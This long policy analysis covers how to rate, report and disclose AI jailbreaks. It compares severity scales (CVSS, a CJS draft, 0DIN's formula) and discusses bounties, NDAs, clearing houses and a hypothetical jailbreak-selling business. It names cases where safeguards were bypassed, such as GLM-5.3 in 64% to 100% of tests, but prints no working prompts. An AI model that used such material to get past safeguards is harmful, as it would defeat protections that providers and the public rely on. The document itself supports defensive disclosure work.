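| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
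| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

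The capability gain axis concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that anyone can copy but that helps only beginners would score high on ease and low on gain. Unreliable output also lowers the gain. If only three of the twenty supposed vulnerabilities a model produces are real, the attacker needs the expertise to pick them out.

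The rater adds up the four scores to get an initial level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one, and a provider with limited staff should set aside many low findings to deal with it.

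Two rules override the simple sum. The first is that a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or widely known it is. In the reading assistant's case, a jailbreak that reveals the ending of a famous novel gains Dev nothing if any encyclopedia gives the plot, but it does gain him something if the novel was published this morning. Under this rule the Amazon method would presumably have scored zero, because Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results.

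The other rule is that a provider can use judgment to raise the initial level but never to lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons to raise it. A single output may be dangerous enough by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable. The provider may have no quick fix, or the jailbreak may be more dangerous when combined with other unfixed findings. The rule stops a provider from lowering the level after seeing an inconvenient total. It protects less against a provider that scores the axes too low in the first place, particularly since a zero for capability gain ends the process.

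Anthropic says it will use the levels to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021, and Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find it at different times.

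In the versions set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find the Log4Shell flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker a new way into a vast number of systems whose owners don't know they are vulnerable. It gets a severe rating. In the present-day version, the model produces the same output, but Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it. Capability gain is therefore zero, and the scoring stops at CJS-0.

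According to Dark Reading's *How Risky Is the Log4j Vulnerability*, the flaw itself scored 10.0, the maximum, on the software industry's scale. That score measures how much damage the flaw can do to a system that was never updated, which is as exposed now as it was in 2021. The jailbreak can still rate CJS-0 because that rating reflects how little a jailbroken model now adds to an attacker's knowledge.

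The example also shows why an old rating can mislead. A provider that rated a jailbreak "critical" two years ago may be able to downgrade it today without fixing anything. The raise-only rule doesn't prevent this, because a new assessment starts from a new calculation.

### How a sale affects the rating

Selling a jailbreak can change its rating even if the technique stays the same. While Ana keeps her method secret, hardly anyone can obtain it, so its discoverability is low. If the method also needs many retries and her skill at rewording, it scores low on ease of weaponization. Ben's web page removes the need for skill, because Dev only has to type in a title. Carla's advertising then brings the page to people who wouldn't have found the method themselves.

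The discoverability axis is hard to apply to this business because it measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and Dev buys only the results. A rater who applied the definition literally would give Ben's secret method a low score, while one who thought mainly about access would give it a high score because anyone with a subscription can use it. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of the axis, which is to estimate how quickly a jailbreak could become a real-world problem.

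A rater may also be unaware of the sale. Suppose a researcher finds the same method as Ana and reports it to the publisher in confidence. The publisher would score discoverability at zero, which would be correct if nobody else had the method. But Ben is already selling access, so the score would be far too low. Adverts are poor evidence that a method is being sold because so many sellers are frauds. The publisher's logs are better evidence, since traces of the method on accounts unconnected with the researcher would mean that someone else had it.

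None of the four axes measures the number of customers, so a service with five buyers can get the same rating as one with five thousand. The axes also omit how long a jailbreak keeps working and how many people are already partway through an attack, although the harm in Clymer and colleagues' simulation depended heavily on the latter. A jailbreak posted on a public forum gets the highest score for discoverability, but the provider can read the post and start fixing the problem that day, while a discreet seller's method may keep working for longer.

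Because the breadth axis covers only the range of attacks a jailbreak makes possible, it also leaves out whether the jailbreak works on several companies' models, which matters a good deal to a broker. A jailbreak can enable every type of cyberattack on one model and fail on all the others.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which developers already share threat information, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar in style to the software industry's scale, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft, so the proposal evidently keeps the central idea of measuring what an attacker gains.

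The clearest change is who backs the scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and the Forum's *Publications* page records that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. A proposal from the Forum therefore involves OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, as well as the companies Anthropic had named as partners in its draft.

A common scale would also make the members' formal agreement to share vulnerabilities, in place since March 2025, more useful. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. A company that receives a warning about a jailbreak has to decide how urgently to respond, and a severity level that both sender and recipient understand would help it decide. But the recipient would still have to do its own rating, because the same jailbreak may produce different capability gains in different models. For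 example, it could make one company's model write expert-level exploits and another's write broken code.

### CVSS and 0DIN's score

Both proposals draw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Barlow (2026) explains in *Beyond CVSS* that the base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with the damage to confidentiality (whether the attacker can read data), integrity (whether they can change it) and availability (whether they can stop a system from working).

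The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is poorly suited to rating jailbreaks because an AI system can produce harmful output while remaining technically secure. For example, a jailbroken model that writes a convincing scam email hasn't leaked data, altered a file or gone offline. CVSS has no metric for the harm the email later causes to someone outside the system.

0DIN, a bounty programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, designed a score for this kind of finding. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* also runs from 0 to 10 and uses this formula:

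score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of the tested companies whose models the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models. R, for "retargetability", is the share of forbidden subjects on which it works. F is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80%. The score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24), or 6.95.

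A jailbreak that works on only one of the ten models, from one of the five companies, but gets perfect answers on every subject would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 6.65. It would rank below the jailbreak in 0DIN's example however dangerous the affected model was, because the formula treats all models alike. 0DIN makes one adjustment for weak safeguards by requiring a jailbreak to work on at least one model from outside the Grok, Mistral and Command R families, which it considers too willing to break their rules.

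0DIN's score also has no term for capability gain. One of its standard tests measures how much of the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book a jailbroken model reproduces word for word. This is a sensible and harmless way to check whether a safeguard has failed, but the book is widely available, so reproducing the chapter gives the user no new capability.

| | CVSS | CJS draft | 0DIN's score |
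|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | A flaw in software | A jailbreak that gives help with cyberattacks | A jailbreak tested on several forbidden subjects |
| Result | 0 to 10 | Level 0 to 4 | 0 to 10 |
| Counts affected companies | No | No | Yes |
| Falls when other tools catch up | No | Yes | No |

The 0DIN score is easier to calculate and less open to dispute than the CJS scale, because three of its four terms are simple proportions. It is also probably the better guide to a jailbreak's resale value, since techniques that work on many models and subjects score higher. The CJS scale is better for deciding whether a finding is an emergency, but using it takes much more judgment.

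The history of CVSS shows the risk of relying on any severity score alone. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity was no better than choosing at random. Many flaws with high scores never attract an attacker. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System instead estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and organisations using it can reportedly get the same protection with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a framework that takes into account whether attackers are using a flaw.

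Jailbreaks have no equivalent forecast. A provider rating a jailbreak would want to know whether anyone is selling it and whether its traces appear in customer traffic. The CJS calculation counts a sale only so far as it makes the technique easier to obtain, and it doesn't count traces in traffic. A rater could raise the level based on either kind of evidence.

Resilient Cyber adds that severity depends on what a model can do where it is deployed. A jailbreak that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. A provider can't assess this for every customer, so businesses would have to adjust the rating themselves, which most never did with CVSS scores.

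### When the baseline moves

When a jailbreak is rated by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, its rating depends on what other companies release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly the available tools can change. In April, only Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. By the end of September, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also had strong abilities of this kind.

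Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which develops GLM-5.3, but CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

If someone had jailbroken Fable 5 in July so that it built working exploits by itself, the capability gain would have been very high. In October, the same jailbreak would have added much less for an attacker who could run GLM-5.3, so the rating would have fallen even though Fable 5 hadn't changed. The drop would be smaller if Fable 5 were still much better at building exploits, which a rater would have to test both models to find out.

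Whether the rating should fall depends on its purpose. A provider deciding what to repair first needs to know how much harm each repair would prevent, and repairing Fable 5 prevents less once attackers have a good substitute. A government concerned about the total danger would not want the rating to fall, because a second route to the same attack does not reduce that danger. Relying on CJS levels alone could mislead the government, since they could fall in a year when attackers became more capable.

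Before it proposed a scale, the Frontier Model Forum warned in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that assessing only the risk a model adds can lead to "risk creep". For example, one developer releases a poorly guarded model, jailbreaks of another developer's model then look minor by comparison, and the second developer relaxes its own safeguards. Each step adds little risk, but the risk accumulates. A fixed baseline avoids this but can penalise a careful developer for abilities that competitors' models already provide. The Forum called the choice between the two an open question.

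Jailbreaks make the baseline even harder to define, because a rater has to decide whether other jailbroken models count as available tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two leading models cost under $300 each to break. If the rater counts what those models can do once jailbroken, a serious failure at a third company may score close to zero, but leaving those capabilities out of the baseline ignores something criminals can buy.

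Raters could reduce the confusion by publishing two figures, a jailbreak's gain over today's tools and its gain over the tools available on a fixed date, along with a list of the tools they compared. The first figure would help engineers decide what to repair, and the second would let governments compare jailbreaks across years.

### Providers that grade themselves

A provider has an interest in low ratings. In June 2026, Anthropic's finding that the Amazon method was minor also supported its case for getting its best product back on sale. That doesn't make the finding wrong. Anthropic named the models it had compared, so anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could repeat the test. But the report wasn't public, so only a small group given access by Anthropic or the government could check the finding. CAISI's favourable opinion, as Anthropic relayed it, was about the strength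 of the safeguards, not the severity of Amazon's finding.

Outside testers have had less success in getting their ratings accepted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute the severity, decide on their own when to make repairs and don't guarantee that they will act on any particular finding. A published scale would at least help testers defend their ratings. If a developer scored the capability gain at 1 and FAR.AI scored it at 3, they could compare the tools each had used as a baseline.

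Testers also have an interest in the rating. A researcher paid more for severe jailbreaks would like a high score, and so would a security company looking for publicity. An independent rater would help with both problems. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets widely used standards for software security, to manage the scale. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data.

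OWASP would be more independent than the Forum, though not entirely. The founding members of its scoring project include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as NIST, the National Security Agency, JP Morgan and MIT. Resilient Cyber's author is also a founding member and admits to being biased.

### Whether raters would agree

Even impartial raters may disagree about severity. The Amazon report drew at least three opinions: the government treated it as a matter of national security, Anthropic called it a minor jailbreak, and Moussouris said it wasn't a jailbreak at all. All three had seen the evidence or been briefed on it. Some of the disagreement was probably about terminology, but some was about what an attacker could do with the method, which a severity scale doesn't settle.

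The CJS draft relies heavily on the rater's judgment. A rater has to decide which tools an attacker would have, how expert the attacker is and how far the technique would work on tasks nobody has tried. If two raters differ by one point on each axis, their totals can differ by four. The choice between 0 and 1 on capability gain matters most, because a rater who chooses 0 never counts the other three axes. In the Amazon case, the whole rating would have depended on that choice.

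Anthropic published the draft with worked examples, which help raters apply the definitions consistently. A better test of consistency would be to have several independent teams rate the same real jailbreak reports. If their ratings were usually within one level of each other, the scale would be good enough to separate urgent findings from trivial ones. If they often differed by two levels, each side in a dispute like the one in June could use the scale to support the opinion it already held.

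### Beyond cyberattacks

The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, so much of the jailbreak trade falls outside it. The intimate images that Storm-2139's customers made would get no rating, and Anthropic puts most fraud outside the scope of its cyber classifiers. Extending the scale to those subjects would mostly require new examples. Extending it to biology would be more difficult because capability gain is harder to measure there.

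Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with at least eight other models during the 18 days before the government lifted its controls, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum describes controlled studies as a common way to measure how a model affects what people can do. Researchers give one group access to a model and another group only existing resources, such as internet search, then compare how well they perform a task, sometimes in a laboratory. A provider that has just received a jailbreak report can't wait for such a study before choosing a severity level, so it would have to rely on earlier studies of the same model or on experts' estimates.

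Biological harm also depends on a longer chain of work, which the Forum divides into stages from the first idea through obtaining materials to release. A model may help greatly with one stage and hardly at all with the next. A jailbreak that gives expert help with one stage could deserve a low rating if the attacker would fail at the others, or a high one if that stage was the only obstacle, and adding up four scores can't distinguish these cases.

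On capability gain, the draft scores output highest when it matches or speeds up expert work, and lower when it helps only novices. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, where novices can already download many tools. In biology, much of the concern is about people who want to cause mass harm but lack the training, so help that an expert would find elementary might matter more than help that an expert could use.

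The Log4Shell example also applies poorly to dangerous biological knowledge. Its rating falls to zero partly because publicity helped defenders, who could install a patch and scan for unpatched systems. Dangerous biological knowledge can become just as public without anyone gaining a comparable defence. A jailbreak that reproduced it would still score zero for capability gain, since the attacker could have found it elsewhere, but that score would be much less reassuring.

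## How can jailbreaks be reported and studied without spreading them?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it to the provider, publish it, keep it secret or sell it. For ordinary software flaws, many researchers use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time for repair. In the summer of 2026, few AI companies offered coordinated disclosure for jailbreaks.

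Suppose Ana has a jailbreak that works on every novel in the reading assistant's catalogue, and hasn't yet decided what to do with it.

| Ana's choice | What she may get | What happens to the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Report it privately | A reward, credit or no reply | The publisher can repair it before others learn of it |
| Publish it | Attention, and a publisher under pressure to act | Anyone can use it until the repair |
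| Keep it secret | No trouble | It works until somebody else finds and reports it |
| Sell it | Money, with a risk of fraud or prosecution | Customers use it until the publisher notices |

She could also combine these choices, for example by selling the jailbreak to Ben and then reporting it for a reward. Publishing gives the most people access to a working jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, so some readers of a public post could be dangerous.

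### Where a finder can report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the reporting channels in August 2026 and found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both reviewers have looked for jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so they know the channels well but would also benefit from better ones.

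Both companies ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted into the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and have their submissions graded under criteria that outsiders couldn't read. Anthropic had a much more open channel for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

| | Anthropic, cyberattacks | Anthropic, weapons | OpenAI, weapons |
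|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Anyone | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants |
| Reward | None | Bounty | Bounty |
| Can the finder publish? | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Can the finder warn other providers? | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two channels to outside pressure. The company opened the cyber channel after the US government's order on Fable 5, when it badly needed to show that it could handle reports. A better reason for more secrecy about weapons is that the answers a jailbreak produces can stay dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed. But that is a reason to keep the answers secret, and the NDAs also cover the researcher's account of a jailbreak that no longer works.

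Brokers benefit particularly from the uncertainty about warning other providers. If Ana's method worked on three companies' assistants and she signed an NDA with one of them, she might not be free to tell the other two, and Ben could move his customers to those companies' assistants. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

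Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs for full prompts and harmful answers, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. Researchers could inform governments and other affected providers immediately. They also want programmes to run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two with a narrow target.

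### Google's approach, and reports that get no answer

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work, and it relies instead on the reporting tools inside its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. The other tool is a form for reporting illegal content, which warns that Google may take no action. Neither has a place to describe a method, so the user can report one bad answer but not the jailbreak that produced it.

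They dispute how long repairs take, but even if Google is right about that, its reason is weak. Slow repairs justify a longer wait before publication, and Google can't start a repair until it knows what the jailbreak is.

Under the rules of SpaceXAI's bounty programme, researchers were to email reports about model behaviour to the safety team. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the team a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that a model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

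Other people who reported jailbreaks describe similar treatment. Futurism reports that when researchers at Ben-Gurion University warned developers about a universal jailbreak, some didn't respond and others said it was outside the scope of their bounty programmes. The security company Mindgard wrote to Anthropic's user safety team in mid-April 2026 and got a form reply about a banned account, according to *Security researchers mindgard gaslit claude forbidden information* (2026). People whose reports went smoothly have less reason to talk to journalists, so these stories don't show how common such treatment is.

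Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to the silence, because a company that documents a risk creates evidence that could later help prove negligence. This is a guess about motive. An unanswered warning is also evidence, and could look worse in court than a prompt fix.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity scale that could make grading less arbitrary. But that same month, OpenAI's new usage policies prohibited unsolicited safety testing, which puts uninvited testers in a worse position.

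*Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, describes a researcher's complaint from early December about two jailbreaks of Claude that he had reported and Anthropic had marked "resolved". He says that one still worked with the same prompts a few days before the company's stock-market listing in November, and that nobody answered his messages about it. That jailbreak has the same name as one in CERT/CC's notice of April 2025. This is one man's account, and the fix may have worked on some models but not others. But unless someone outside the company repeats the test, the public can conclude from "resolved" only that the company has closed the report.

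### Would paying finders stop them from selling?

The case for bounties depends on finders comparing offers. Suppose Ben offers Ana $2,000 for her jailbreak and the publisher advertises a bounty of $5,000. If Ana thinks there is a 30% chance that the publisher will accept her report, the bounty is worth $1,500 to her on average, and Ben's offer is better. The publisher could beat Ben's offer by raising the bounty to $7,000, which would be worth $2,100 to her. It could also keep the bounty at $5,000 and convince her that her chance is 50%, making it worth $2,500. Clear criteria and a right of appeal may therefore attract finders as effectively as a larger bounty.

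The comparison fails if Ana takes both offers. She could collect Ben's $2,000, report the jailbreak the next day and expect $3,500 in total. An NDA is unlikely to stop someone who is already dealing with criminals. The publisher could hold back part of the reward until it had checked other accounts for the same method, but this would penalise an honest finder whenever someone else had found the method independently.

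A bounty can hurt brokers even if it never changes a seller's mind. If it pays honest people to search, one of them may find and report the jailbreak that Ben is selling. How often this happens depends on how often honest and dishonest searchers find the same jailbreaks, which nobody outside the providers can measure. A bounty could also backfire if it encourages people to search but their findings are then rejected, leaving them with a working jailbreak and no buyer except Ben.

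Evidence from software flaws offers only weak support for the idea that good pay and treatment keep finders from selling to criminals. Lawful buyers can pay well. For example, Apple paid $150,000 for a single flaw in the system that runs its AI features on its servers (Amir 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). But the finder was the founder and chief technology officer of a company, and probably wouldn't have sold the flaw to criminals anyway. As a warning of what can happen when a company makes legal threats or breaks its promises, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. That case suggests that bad treatment can drive finders to publish flaws, but it doesn't show that they would sell them to criminals.

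No one seems to have studied whether paying people to report jailbreaks reduces illicit sales. Such a study would have been hard to do in August 2026, because the providers' paid reporting channels were closed to most people and Anthropic's open channel didn't pay. The independent programme 0DIN pays for jailbreaks, but any fall in sales after it opened could have had many other causes.

The best-documented individual case fits the theory poorly. In August 2025, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator publicly announced a jailbreak of OpenAI's new GPT-OSS models. Dataconomy (2025) notes that OpenAI had just launched a $500,000 challenge inviting people to report new risks in those models. Because the models were open-weight, a private report couldn't have led OpenAI to fix the copies people had already downloaded. But Pliny also turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic,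 according to Latent Space's podcast *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025). The podcast's description presents the group Pliny leads as committed to "radical transparency". Payment won't persuade someone who objects to secrecy to keep a jailbreak private, but it might still attract finders who mainly want to be paid, and they are the ones a broker is likely to recruit.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, so that a finder could submit a jailbreak once and reach every affected company. It would work in four stages:

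1. Users and researchers submit jailbreaks at any time of year, after an identity check and under a limited NDA.
2. The clearing house grades each one against a common standard, with help from outside specialists.
3. It notifies all affected developers and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, and gives the developers a fixed period for repair.
4. When the period ends, it pays the finder from a fund supplied by the developers, helps the finder publish, and releases statistics on how quickly each model's jailbreaks were repaired.

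Jailbreak reporting can follow the model of CERT/CC, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

CERT/CC has already handled jailbreaks, and its April 2025 notice gives some idea of how well this works. It contacted five companies on March 6, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8, then published on April 25, which gave the first five 50 days to respond and X 17. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had made statements and changed their services, but the only statement it printed was from DeepSeek, which considered the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its architecture. It listed the status of the other six companies as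 unknown, so readers can't tell from the notice which companies had fixed what.

CERT/CC can pass on a report and set a publication date, but it can't make a company respond. With a software flaw, the deadline puts pressure on the company because publication will show customers that they are exposed. A clearing house couldn't responsibly publish a prompt that still produced instructions for a chemical weapon, so its deadline would create less pressure. It could instead publish the company's name, the jailbreak's severity and the number of days without a repair, which makes the statistics in the proposal more important than they may look.

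The proposal has other difficulties. A clearing house would hold unrepaired jailbreaks for many companies' models, and a thief who broke in could steal them all. Identity checks would discourage finders who value anonymity, such as Pliny, who disguised his voice on the Latent Space podcast. Funding from the developers would raise doubts about the clearing house's independence, though fewer than the present system does by letting each company grade reports about its own product.

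Notifying governments also has a drawback that Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't discuss. Willison (2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement on the order, which took Fable 5 off the market and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. After seeing what followed the Amazon report, someone who finds a similar jailbreak might hesitate to tell a government. A common severity scale would help only if officials used it before acting.

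### Legal protection for good-faith testers

To find a jailbreak, a tester usually has to ask a model for things its provider forbids. Security researchers have the same problem with software, and many companies address it with a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such promises may not clearly protect jailbreakers, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes they cover.

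The most likely penalty is a closed account, but publication can also bring a lawsuit. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reports that a judge ordered a published iPhone exploit offline after a lawsuit accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets. The case didn't involve a chatbot's usage rules, and a safe harbour for jailbreakers wouldn't cover stolen secrets. But the case shows how quickly a court can become involved once a finding is public.

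A safe harbour for jailbreaks would need conditions that a provider can check, because Ana could also call herself a tester. The provider might ask testers to register an account, stay within agreed subjects and report a working jailbreak within a few days. As with vetted access, registration would also leave fewer honest people among the suspicious accounts. A dishonest tester could still register as cover, but the provider would know which account to examine if the same method appeared elsewhere. But a company can waive only its own claims, so a safe harbour wouldn't protect a tester from a prosecutor or another company.

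Testers also have to prove their findings without causing harm. In *Hacking OpenAI*, Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini (2026) describe using ordinary security flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on July 25. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they used one employee's coding tool to submit a proposed change to an internal code repository. They published on September 13, 50 days later, with a list of the available patches. The finding still brought their small company wide attention, including a CBS News article, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026).

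Jailbreaks are harder to prove safely, because the obvious evidence is the dangerous answer itself. 0DIN's *Harry Potter* test avoids this problem, but a provider can reply that the same method might not work on a more dangerous request. Barton-Cooper's redacted screenshots are a compromise, since they show what kind of answer the model gave without passing on the instructions.

### What researchers can safely publish

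Defensive research has to describe attacks to some extent, or nobody can tell what a defence stops. Researchers can limit what they disclose in several ways, but each requires readers to trust some claims they cannot check.

Aggregate results reveal the least about how to carry out a jailbreak. In a talk for the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models. These figures are useful to governments and buyers, and they include no prompts an attacker could use. But readers have to trust the institute's testers, because a team with different skills might need two hours or twenty.

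Researchers can describe a jailbreak experiment but redact the working prompt. They can also number the parts of the prompt and report how much less often it works without each one, while keeping the parts private. Other scientists can then follow the reasoning but can't rerun the test.

Restricted datasets let a few people study jailbreaks without spreading them. Brown and colleagues needed harmful questions to test their per-user buffer, and settled on 50 about biology and some about cybersecurity. They withheld the full set from the public and promised only controlled access. They published success rates for several kinds of attack on seven models, and the process they had used to narrow 4,800 candidate questions to the final set. Another team could use that process to build a similar test, but so could a malicious team with enough skill and patience.

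Brown and colleagues acknowledge that describing attacks could help attackers. They argue that suppressing the methods would probably slow work on countermeasures, and that the benefit to researchers outweighs the added risk. Their argument is plausible for general methods, which skilled attackers can often work out for themselves, but less so for a finished prompt that a novice could copy. In practice, researchers tend to set the limit on what they publish at roughly this point.

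CERT/CC's notice explains in a short paragraph what kind of prompting each jailbreak uses, but doesn't include a prompt that works. A provider that wasn't on CERT/CC's list could use this description to test its own model. An experienced jailbreaker could probably use it too, so omitting the prompt mainly protects against people without the skill to write their own.

Waiting for a repair makes all these choices easier, but a retrained classifier may stop only the reported version of a technique. Researchers who then publish the full prompt could give attackers a good starting point for a new version.

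Anthropic presents the usual argument for openness about software flaws, that defenders gain more than attackers because they learn what to fix. This applies only partly to jailbreaks, because only the provider can repair a hosted model, and it could learn what to fix from a private report. The public does gain from knowing that a jailbreak exists, how serious it is and how long it has gone unrepaired, but a report can disclose all of this without including the prompt. A business with this information might add its own filters or choose a different model.

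### How secrecy can protect a provider

The same secrecy can hide a provider's failure to act. If researchers can't say what they found, a company can call a jailbreak minor, leave it unfixed and advertise its safeguards as unbeaten. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think existing NDAs do more for companies' reputations than for public safety.

A recent example from software seems to support them. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes flaws that the company Alt Security found in tools built on a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had identified publicly, but many of the dozens it had reported privately had not yet been fixed. Publicity may have sped up the repairs, or Alt Security may have waited for the fixes before publishing.

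A fixed deadline for publication is the usual protection against indefinite delay. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, the deadline could apply only to a general description, while the prompt stays private for longer. Someone other than the provider would also have to confirm the fix. A second team under the same confidentiality rules could rerun the original prompts and safely publish whether they still work.

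### A jailbreak announced but withheld

In July 2026, a tester announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the method, so readers did not get a working tool. It is unclear whether any provider received the details or fixed the flaw, and outsiders could not tell from the announcement alone whether the jailbreak was universal or even real.

Publishing more wouldn't necessarily have settled the matter. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that Pliny, the hacker whose claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 was disputed by Anthropic in June, had posted examples. Readers could see some of the evidence but still had to choose between Pliny's word and the company's.

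A tester who withholds a jailbreak prompt could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code computed from its text, to prove later that the prompt existed when the fingerprint was published. The fingerprint can't show that the prompt worked, so someone both sides trust would have to run it on a named version of the model and publish the result.

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported a similar case in the same month, the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute's prompts stayed private, as the tester's did, but OpenAI confirmed the finding in its system card. The public could therefore see that both an outside tester and the provider agreed the jailbreaks were real.
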